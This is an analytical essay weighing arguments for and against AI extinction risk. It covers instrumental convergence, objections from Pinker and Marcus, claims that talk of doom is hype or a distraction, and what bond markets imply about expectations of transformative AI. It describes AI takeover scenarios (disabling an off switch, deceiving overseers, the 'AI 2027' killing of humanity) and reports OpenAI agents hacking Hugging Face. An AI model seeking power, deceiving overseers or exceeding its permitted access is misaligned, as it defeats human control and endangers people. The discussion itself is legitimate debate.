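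Instrumental convergence has limits. In a 2021 paper, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many simple environments the best strategy for most possible goals involves keeping options open, which they interpreted as seeking power. The theorem concerns perfect decision-makers with goals drawn from a very wide range, whereas real AI systems are imperfect and companies don't pick their goals at random. Gaining power also doesn't always help a system achieve its goal. The coffee robot would leave its switch alone if disabling it hindered its task more than it helped, and a system with a small, short task would gain nothing from a factory.

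Intelligence is still connected to domination through *c*, though not in the way Pinker attacks. A more intelligent system would probably find easier ways to disable a switch or deceive an overseer, so *c* falls as ability rises. The same goal that makes a weak system obedient might then make a strong one seize control. The good behaviour of present models is therefore only limited reassurance about stronger ones.

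Pinker's reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens by quoting the grimmer ending of "AI 2027", which Alexander co-wrote, to show how far-fetched it is. But the machine in that passage doesn't kill people out of a lust for power. It has been building factories and solar panels around them, and kills them when it finds them "too much of an impediment". Readers may find the story incredible for other reasons, but Pinker's account of how ambition evolved doesn't apply to it.

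Another weakness of the evolutionary account is that language models learn from the writing of people, who did evolve in competition with one another. A good deal of that writing is about status, revenge and conquest, and a model could pick up something like those motives by imitation. It could equally pick up kindness, as Patel hoped when he raised the point about human text with Yudkowsky.

According to Robbins, Alexander argued that machines can acquire goals their builders never intended, and Pinker argued that machines' dependence on people gives people some protection. People make the chips and generate the electricity, so an AI that killed them would soon stop running. Alexander expects people to hand these jobs over to machines. Pinker's point is a serious objection to scenarios in which an AI attacks before it has robots. The objection fails once machines run the mines, power stations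 and chip factories, and companies would have commercial reasons to automate all of them.

Four days after the essay appeared, Pinker discussed on a sceptics' podcast whether intelligence brings a desire for power (*AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer, 2026).

### Safety as ordinary engineering

Pinker and LeCun both expect engineers to make AI safe as they develop it, as they did with earlier machines. LeCun's favourite comparison is the jet engine, which became extremely reliable through decades of improvement, without anyone proving in advance that it could never fail.

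Jordan also admires engineers, but he doesn't think the leading AI companies behave like them. In summer 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Jordan told Cerf that this showed "bad engineering practices" and that the company had let the agents do anything and even encouraged them. He said chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

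Jordan meant this as a rebuke to people who saw the hack as a sign of machines turning against humanity, but it is also a problem for Pinker and LeCun. If safety comes from professional discipline, and the companies with the most powerful systems lack it, nobody should expect safety to come automatically. Pinker doesn't rely only on engineers' good sense. His safeguards, as Robbins describes them, include legal liability for harm, but liability is no more use against extinction here than in Hanson's proposal.

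Aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied the wreckage of crashes. How well the comparison fits AI depends on whether Yudkowsky is right that the first serious failure of a superintelligence would be the last. If failures continue to worsen gradually, engineers will have many accidents to learn from, but they would still have to apply the lessons in time, despite commercial pressure to release the next model.

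### The sceptics' record on language models

In his letter, Alexander also attacks Pinker's forecasting record. He says that at each stage since 2019, when GPT-2 was the best-known language model, Pinker thought it implausible that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was.

In 2022 Pinker, Alexander, Marcus, Aaronson and others argued by email and on blogs about whether larger models would keep getting better. In his introduction to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson recalls that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Marcus had collected simple questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. In one, somebody puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and the model has to give the total. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes.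 Alexander predicted that they would stop, and GPT-4 did answer the trophy question correctly.

In 2023 Pinker told the *Harvard Gazette* that models still couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Later models passed such tests and did much harder things. Alexander says that an internal OpenAI model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 has solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Mowshowitz writes that the proofs have kept coming "fast and furious", and that Google is now producing them too.

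Alexander chose these quotations to embarrass an opponent, and the last is milder than he makes it sound, since someone can doubt exponential improvement and still expect steady progress. In Marcus's partial defence, he argued in 2022 that making language models bigger would not be enough, and companies have since added other methods, such as training models to reason at length and letting them run code. Even so, both men treated the models' blunders in 2022 as signs of a deep limitation, and most of these disappeared within a year or two. Anyone who relied on their judgement would have badly underestimated the systems of 2026.

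These mistakes remove one reason for calm, the belief that AI will stay too weak to threaten anyone. They also count against the theory behind them. Pinker expected progress to stall partly because he thought there was no general intelligence to increase, and he still uses that idea to argue that the concept of superintelligence is confused.

But predicting what machines will be able to do doesn't tell us what goals they will have. Chess programs surpassed every human player without developing any interest in the world beyond the board. Even if Pinker had been wrong about what every model since GPT-2 could do, he could still be right that ability alone doesn't produce ambition. Alexander correctly predicted that models would learn to count trophies, but that doesn't show he can predict how they will treat people.

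In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, an essay on the limits of responsible scepticism, Williams (2026) separates claims about AI's direction from claims about its speed and scale. The sceptics lost the argument about direction, but that does not settle whether AI will transform the world within a few years. Pinker's point about slow experiments still bears on that question, because proving theorems requires no experiments.

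### Marcus and extinction by 2030

Marcus has a different objection, which doesn't depend on AI remaining weak or lacking ambition. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just left Anthropic, told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that humans might not exist in five years. Within days, Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that viewers needn't worry about that scenario, though AI is already doing harm and many other risks are real.

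Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks and considered him a credible source on what people inside the companies believe. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, had confirmed that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10 percent within ten years, in a post with more than 37 million views. Marcus accepts that they are sincere but doubts that technical experts know much about how the rest of the world works.

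Marcus doesn't think machines are trying to take over or will be any time soon. He also thinks they are not yet superintelligent, though he presumes they will be eventually. Even if machines were superintelligent and trying to take over, and nobody could unplug them, he says someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence lead to the death of every human. He has never seen anyone do this with "nuance and sophistication". He considers the book by Yudkowsky and Soares the best attempt and praises it as a call to take AI risk seriously, but finds its account of the extinction weak. He also thinks people who imagine a war between humans and machines know very little about war.

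Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. Humans live on remote islands and in polar stations, and some are always on submarines. "AI 2027" tries to address this, in the passage that Pinker quotes, by having the AI release a dozen biological weapons in major cities and then send drones after the survivors in bunkers and at sea. This is an explanation, but it covers what would be the most complicated military operation in history in only two sentences.

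Marcus's objection is therefore strong against extinction and strongest against extinction by 2030. It is much weaker against Hubinger's estimate, which covers a longer period, and against a permanent loss of control, which would not require an AI to find every survivor. Marcus also agrees with the people he criticises that the main safety problem is unsolved, writing that none of the safety work they have paid for has led to a "demonstrated, implemented solution to the core problem". He presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually, in which case a solution would still be needed.

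## The objection that talk of extinction is hype or a distraction

Marcus disputes one step of the extinction argument but accepts that the people making it are sincere. Many critics of the AI industry ignore the argument's steps and object to talk of extinction itself. They say that it distracts from present harms, that it advertises AI, that it helps large companies get rules that shut out rivals, or that it comes from something like a religion. Even if all four complaints are true, AI could still kill everyone. But most viewers can't check the technical argument and have to decide whom to trust, so the motives of those who make it are relevant.

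### Attention for present harms

The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru were among the first to object that talk of extinction is a distraction. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, they and two co-authors replied that the harm comes from people and companies using AI now, for instance by exploiting workers and taking other people's data. A *Nature* editorial that summer, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made a similar argument: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

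In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that, whatever tech executives believe, their warnings give them a "highly convenient" way to avoid addressing the damage AI is already known to be doing. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development in September 2026. Lennard points out that they did so just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

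The objection also concerns whose suffering counts. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' fear of extinction has little to do with the dangers poorer countries already face, such as the disinformation campaigns Kenya experienced before chatbots existed.

Lennard's evidence about timing is suggestive, but the executives spoke within days of Coxon's resignation and may have been responding to that. Coxon had just left Anthropic and so had little reason to protect it from protests about data centres. The opposition Lennard describes also grew during three years of extinction warnings, so the warnings can't have been a very effective distraction.

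Some critics of the industry even think the warnings may help their cause. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity but thinks the idea may fuel the movement against AI companies. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* cites both extinction and lesser catastrophes as reasons to take power away from the companies.

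Companies can also use the distraction argument for their own purposes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists both Gebru and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, as people who make it. Gebru wants regulators to act on present harms, while Meta had an obvious interest in avoiding regulation of its future models.

### The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

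Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They used the paid survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

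Participants in three treatment groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its present harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

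The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines in points on the rating scale. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. Asterisks mark the effects that remained significant after the correction.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
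| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would matter (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. In the first study they also made people slightly more worried about present harms, rather than distracting from them. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

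The drop of 0.42 is the only result that looks like distraction. After the correction, its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The larger third study found no drop. It also used a steadier measure, since participants rated every statement, whereas in the second study each rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. The published figures imply a 95 percent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the third study's result, which rules out a large drop but not a small one. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the finding. The text is more careful, reporting no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

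A bigger limitation is that participants could give higher scores to both extinction and biased software, whereas editors have limited space on the front page and legislatures have limited time in session. The extinction headlines in the experiment also didn't replace other news, because the control group read none. Reading five headlines in a survey is also a poor substitute for seeing weeks of coverage, and the participants read them two years before Anthropic employees said on the record that AI might kill everyone.

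In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The third study was the team's own replication. In September 2026, the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still called the question contested. It concluded that the experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leave open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For the opposing view, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

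Institutions' actions in 2023 don't settle whether talk of extinction distracted from AI's present harms, because nobody knows what they would have done if extinction had stayed out of the news. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's research institute $1.1 million in August, after the extinction statement. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

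In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) thinks the press's obsession with doomsday hides the fact that American public-interest regulators no longer function. If he is right, people who warn about extinction risk should be equally worried, since their proposals also need working regulators.

### Danger as advertising

Another complaint is that the warnings help sell the product. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic who warns that AI could outwit all of humanity is, in effect, repeating the seller's claim that it is extraordinarily capable. If AI were that capable, it could surely handle routine work such as managing a company's invoices, and investors might think it worth an enormous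 share of society's money.

The best evidence for this objection is that executives have been warning about extinction since 2023 without visibly hurting their business. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, says the financial columnist Matt Levine keeps pointing out that Altman's version of the warning is a very good sales pitch. But AI models also improved enormously during those years, which would have attracted investors anyway. And the September warnings don't look like successful advertising. Lennard notes that AI shares fell in the following days, though share prices fall for many reasons. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, thinks the episode revealed how deeply people distrust the whole industry.

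One version of the advertising theory is that people warn about AI to gain status. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) writes that most people who call AI dangerous "need it to be dangerous" because that makes them important. As evidence, he says the same people predicted mass unemployment until late 2023, then switched to extinction when the jobs didn't disappear. But Yudkowsky was arguing about "foom", or rapid AI self-improvement, in 2008, and the extinction statement came out in May 2023, before the supposed switch. As a technology entrepreneur, Messer could also benefit from his own forecast of "the most magical stretch of history".

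Hype does damage if the claims behind it are false. In *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands* (Zitron, 2026), Ed Zitron, a critic who writes mainly about the industry's finances, announced a guide to how "buzz" around OpenAI and Anthropic had concentrated risk in the world's debt markets, and warned that readers could end up paying through their pension funds. This gives investors a good reason to demand evidence of what AI can do, but that evidence has sometimes arrived, as it did with the Riemann hypothesis.

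### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle noticed that two very different groups gained from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. Both groups could benefit without conspiring or even liking each other.

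The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI. His bootleggers are the heads of AI companies, who would make more money if the government approved a few suppliers and protected them from start-ups and from open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. He expects the bootleggers to get their way, as he thinks they usually do.

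Altman had given Andreessen a good example three weeks earlier by telling a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. A large company can easily afford the lawyers and tests that a licence requires, but the expense may put a start-up out of business. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a 2025 paper in *AI & Society* argues that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to this sort of capture by powerful incumbents. This is plausible, since the companies know more about their models than any regulator does and can use that knowledge to shape the rules.

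Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), by Matthew Petti, adds that the public would lose too. Petti fears that enforcing a ban on uncontrolled research would leave AI in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly", and that outsiders would no longer know how far the technology had advanced or have the tools to defend themselves against harmful uses. He points out that even in the happier ending of "AI 2027", the president brings all American AI labs under central control.

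However, companies have often behaved differently when legislators proposed an actual law. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties only on models that cost more than $100 million to train, sparing nearly every start-up. If Andreessen's theory were right, the largest companies should have welcomed the bill. Andreessen's own firm, which invests in start-ups, also opposed it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm have since helped fund the same political campaign against strict AI laws.

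Incumbents may also gain by proposing weak rules to prevent stronger ones. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls Amodei's proposals for pacing "relatively toothless" and sees no sign that Anthropic is holding back its own models. This is nearly the opposite of Andreessen's complaint, because a weak rule can't keep a rival out of the market. Who gains therefore depends on the rule. A licence that every developer needs would favour Anthropic and OpenAI, while a duty that covers only models that are very expensive to train would fall mainly on them.

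### A new faith

The last complaint is that extinction talk comes from a closed movement with religious habits of mind. Most versions are about the Rationalists, an internet community devoted to clear thinking that formed around Yudkowsky's writings and the forum LessWrong. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist who wrote a 2025 book against Silicon Valley's visions of the future, discussed where these ideas come from with the computer scientist Cal Newport in *The Myth of AI Doom, with Cal Newport* (2026), an episode of Becker's podcast Dreaming Against The Machine. Karpf says Newport had argued in the *New York Times* that Rationalism is essentially a cult. Karpf agrees, and calls its members ideologues who have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions.

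The parallels with religion are easy to find. Shullenberger (2026), in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, quotes an essay that Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager, when he still hoped to bring superintelligence about. Yudkowsky called its pursuit "the Interim Meaning of Life". The software engineer Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025 where nearly five hundred people sang about humanity's possible extinction with a choir of 28 while the lights went out one by one. Many of those attending worked for organisations that build AI or try to contain it. Duncan also describes the Zizians, a violent splinter group that he links to at least six killings.

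The killings are shocking but provide no evidence about machines. More usefully, Duncan says that the people who evaluate AI companies and the people they evaluate belong to one circle of forty or fifty acquaintances. Agreement among fifty friends who persuaded one another is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people who reached the same view independently. Duncan wants evaluators to declare their interests and outsiders to repeat their work, which would be sensible whatever one thinks of the Rationalists.

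The cult theory predicts some things badly. Karpf writes that Rationalists want the industry to regulate itself, but Yudkowsky and Soares, who are as central to the movement as anyone, want governments to ban superintelligence. Members also quarrel in public about what to do, and "AI 2027" graded its own predictions and published the disappointing result. The theory also can't easily explain Hinton and Bengio, who had long careers in AI research before they began warning about the risk.

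Newport also has an objection that takes Anthropic's employees at their word and doesn't depend on calling anyone a cultist. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026), he finds it outrageous that they say they may be building something that kills everyone and still intend to continue, even though he doubts the danger. The next day, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026), he wrote that the companies are "many, many key technical innovations away" from superintelligence. He dismisses the idea that AI could make those innovations itself as a trope from the 1960s, but the idea's age doesn't make it wrong.

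### Alexander's reply

In October, Scott Alexander answered the critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He says it is "clearly false" that AI companies promote talk of extinction for advertising, distraction or regulatory capture. He argues that experts without company ties are just as worried, that company leaders held these views before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

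For the first argument, he cites a 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He also cites people who risked or gave up money to speak out. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, and Coxon probably gave up millions.

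This shows that companies did not invent the fear, although the science writer Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls it a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". But the line between insiders and outsiders is less clear than Alexander's argument requires. Hinton worked for Google until he resigned in 2023. Christiano, whom Alexander lists among those who left OpenAI, now sits on its board. Karpf predicted that Coxon would soon have another well-paid job in AI safety.

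His evidence about company leaders is strongest for Amodei. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he took part in a debate with Yudkowsky and others about the danger of superintelligence. The record is 62 pages long. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped companies could cooperate to prevent one, which is close to what he now calls pacing. Claude didn't exist in either year, so he can't have made up the fear to sell it.

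The same history supports the claim that warnings are bad for business. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. By Hedley's account, Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This suggests that Brockman didn't see the coalition as a way to beat competitors, though he badly wanted to beat them. But a market leader in 2026 might benefit from the idea even if it looked useless to a small laboratory in 2017.

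Alexander's evidence about sincerity doesn't answer the best versions of the objections, because those versions assume sincerity. Andreessen's Baptists believe what they say, Lennard sets belief aside, and Jacobin and Karpf both accept that the researchers are sincere. A sincere belief can still serve an interest, and companies may select for people whose beliefs suit them. Someone who believes that superintelligence is coming and that careful people should build it has a reason to join Anthropic, while someone who believes that nobody should build it has a reason to stay away. So even if every employee is honest, the company could still be full of people whose fears are compatible with its business.

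Alexander observes that people on both sides of the debate have financial interests, since LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Executives' statements may also be poor evidence of what they believe. According to Duncan, Musk called Coxon's warning a psy-op, but Legum reports that within a week Musk was saying people should believe the employees who call their models dangerous.

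The most awkward example of a belief serving an interest comes from Alexander's own side. Some risk advocates think that employees who consider their AI company reckless should resign and alert the public. Alexander opposes this. According to Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he wants to keep open the option of having the more responsible companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, then use their lead over less careful rivals to make it safe. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and has admired Alexander since his teens, compares this with an American entrepreneur's openly domineering call to win the race. He finds the tones quite different but calls the plans "basically the exact same thing". They would differ in practice only once the leading company had to give up some of its lead for safety.

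## Whether markets and bets count against the risk

Anyone who can't judge people's motives can look at what investors do with their money. If many well-informed investors expected AI to kill everyone, they would save, borrow and trade differently, and prices would change. *What the markets really think about AI* (The Japan Times, 2025) says prices are worth looking at because markets combine the views of many sophisticated people risking money on their convictions.

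### Cowen's challenge

In 2023 Tyler Cowen asked people who feared AI why they weren't shorting the market, which means betting that prices will fall. Some said they saw no reason to gamble. Cowen replied that for people with their beliefs, shorting would be a hedge, a kind of insurance against a disaster they already expected. A post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023), had also publicised an essay on what interest rates imply about AI.

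By late summer 2026 Cowen was challenging worriers to turn their fears into predictions that someone could invest in. The policy writer Matthew Yglesias replied that most of the investment advice he had heard from risk advocates was bullish. He had bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia on their advice, but hadn't followed their suggestion to take a job at Anthropic for the stock. Some recommended options that pay off only if the whole stock market rises sharply. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) divides their view into two claims, that AI will quickly become transformative and that this might cause extinction. The second claim drives their policy proposals, but the first matters far more to an investor, so the opposite financial position is that AI is a bubble.

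This is a good answer to the charge that risk advocates don't act on their beliefs. But someone who expected AI to cure every disease would have bought the same shares, so the profits are evidence of rapid progress, not of danger. Yglesias admits it is "a little embarrassing" that the worriers' position isn't easier to distinguish from optimism. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* lists buying Nvidia shares as one of two common answers to Cowen. The other, that markets can't price an event nobody can foresee, is awkward for anyone who claims to foresee it.

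Shorting shares would have been a poor trade even for Yudkowsky. In his scenario, AI becomes more capable until everyone dies in the same second, so share prices might rise until the last day and short sellers would lose money throughout. A better test would use a price that should move in the same direction whether investors expect AI to bring wealth or death.

### What extinction would do to interest rates

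The essay on Cowen's blog, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, proposed the long-term real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. In a simple economic model it has three parts:

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is impatience, or how much people prefer spending now to later, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. The last term multiplies *g*, the growth rate of consumption, by γ, the coefficient from Jones's model that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists call this equation the Ramsey rule and usually count δ as part of ρ.

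If impatience is 1 percent, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the real interest rate is 3 percent, so a lender will give $100 today for $103 next year. If there is also a 2 percent chance that nobody will be alive to repay or collect the loan, the lender needs about $105, and the rate rises to about 5 percent. Fast growth also raises the rate. People who expect to be 30 percent richer next year would rather borrow and spend now, and few want to save, so lenders can charge much more.

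| Growth per year | Real rate with no extinction risk | Real rate with a 2% yearly extinction risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 13% |
| 30% | 31% | 33% |

Expecting either utopia or extinction from AI should raise interest rates, because people have little reason to save if they expect to be rich anyway and none if they expect to be dead. Share prices are a worse guide because hopes of AI profits push them up while fear of extinction pushes them down.

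There is some evidence that people behave this way when their own lives are at stake. Chow and his co-authors cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened life expectancy. They also cite a study of Huntington's disease, which shortens life expectancy to about 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. No such data exist for a danger to everyone at once, though a few studies found that Americans who feared nuclear war saved less.

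Chow and colleagues modeled what real interest rates would be if investors believed a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which put the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving at 2 percent at first, rising to 4 percent. They assumed that such an AI would have a 15 percent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise growth to 30 percent. The model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if transformative AI was never coming. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent. Because the model's estimate was too high even without AI, the difference of about three points between its two estimates matters more than their level. An even chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 points, and real rates in their data had never gone above 5 percent. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the forecasts with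 the shortest timelines.

That conclusion is about timing. Raising the assumed chance that AI would kill everyone from zero to 100 percent increased the predicted interest rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. Low interest rates therefore count about as much against the view that AI will soon make everyone rich as against the view that it will soon kill everyone.

The test is also much better at detecting near-certainty than a moderate risk. Hubinger's figure of at least 10 percent within ten years is about 1 percent a year, which would add roughly one percentage point to a ten-year rate. In 2022, the American 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points, which Chow and his co-authors attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. If investors had come to share Hubinger's fear that year, the effect would have been hard to see in the data. Yudkowsky gives no date, so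 investors could share his near-certainty without any effect on today's bonds if they expected the danger to be far enough in the future.

### Bond markets since ChatGPT

The 30-year real rate rose further after 2022, to roughly 2.5 percent in 2025, still far below anything the short forecasts imply. In March 2026, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't shown up in interest rates. Bond yields, the returns investors get on bonds, were high that October, but Trading Economics' *US Futures Turn Lower on Tech Volatility* (2026) linked them to war in the Middle East and the threat of further Federal Reserve rate rises.

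A more direct test is to see how markets react to news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines American government bonds around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check that this wasn't chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. They also divided the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. The falls were statistically significant only around the 17 releases where that date had moved earlier.

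Yields fell on good news about AI progress, when the simple theory predicts a rise. Thirty dates is a small sample, and the overall result is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests with a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not with a window of 30. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no clear pattern around the same dates, which is odd if the releases were important news.

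Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title's question "No". Andrews and Farboodi interpret their own result almost the opposite way. They think investors must take transformative AI seriously, because its arrival moves the price of bonds that have nothing to do with AI. In their simplest model, an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points, or some combination of the two. "Extreme outcome" covers both extinction and limitless wealth. Their first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), calls these "doom" and "bliss" and shows that they affect bond prices identically, since an extra dollar is worthless in either case.

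Falling fear of extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. The yearly chance investors gave such outcomes would have had to drop by almost 3 percentage points over 30 releases, so it would have had to start at 3 percent or more. That is hard to reconcile with a total real rate of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022.

Economists have suggested other reasons for the fall. AI's gains may go mainly to wealthy people, who save much of what they receive and so push rates down. Or AI may make government debt safer. Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron calculate in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending, and that an extra tenth of a percentage point of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American debt. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against an American default moved little,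 which counts somewhat against the idea that AI makes the debt safer.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that bond yields fell around releases of models that companies keep on their own servers, but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Investors might fear models that nobody can withdraw, or they might expect cheap models to speed up growth. Either could raise yields, so bond prices don't show which explanation is right.

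Interest rates could also be stable because strong expectations cancel out. When people are unsure how rich they will be, they save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate by ½γ² times the variance of growth. If γ is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is ten percentage points, the rate falls by two points, enough to offset the effect of a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction. Wachter and Wachter find a similar effect in a 2026 model based on technology companies' investment plans. In their model, expected long-term growth is about 7 percent a year, but the risk is so great that the safe interest rate rises by only about half a point.

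Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, extra money stays valuable and they have a reason to keep saving. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the paper that grew out of the 2023 essay, accepts that this kind of growth may not raise rates, but notes that expected extinction still would. A disaster that left survivors might lower them, since people who expect to live through hard times save for them.

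### September 2026

On 10 September 2026, investors seemed relaxed about talk of AI doom. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reported that some thought it was good for business, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. The investor Paul Kedrosky said opinion was "all over the map". Some people worried that such talk would lead the White House to take a stake in AI companies and dilute their shares.

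Eight days later, Galloway (2026) wrote in *Oppenheimer, Inc* that Coxon's resignation had set off a "global panic", and linked to a report that warnings about AI had pushed down futures on the technology-heavy Nasdaq index. The fall shows that investors were paying attention, but they may not have feared for their lives. They might have expected stricter laws or slower releases, which would reduce AI companies' profits.

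Lenders should have demanded much higher interest if they had started to expect extinction. Cowen (2026), in *Wednesday assorted links*, passed on a version of this point the same week: "In an all-or-nothing scenario, bond interest rates would go to the moon." This is right for someone who expects either death or enormous wealth very soon, but less clear for someone who thinks an ordinary future is still the most likely.

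### Why investors might miss a real danger

An investor can't spend profits after extinction, so betting that interest rates will rise pays off only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. If an AI killed everyone overnight, the bet would never pay. Chow and his co-authors answer that this argument requires both a very sudden takeover and investors who fail to see it coming.

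They also point out that a borrower can benefit even if other investors never change their minds. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of extinction next year can borrow $10 at no interest and expect to repay $5 on average. People who warn of the risk could spend the money on safety research now. In practice, few people can borrow large sums for decades at the rate the government pays, and a borrower who turned out to be wrong would still have to repay the debt.

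Prices reflect the beliefs of people with a lot of money to invest, and few of them expect extinction. Private investors held about $17 trillion of American government debt when the essay appeared, far more than worried AI researchers could influence. By the essay's estimate, if real interest rates were three percentage points too low, investors could make $1 trillion by betting on a rise. That profit should tempt people who don't care about AI safety, but only once they are convinced that rates will rise.

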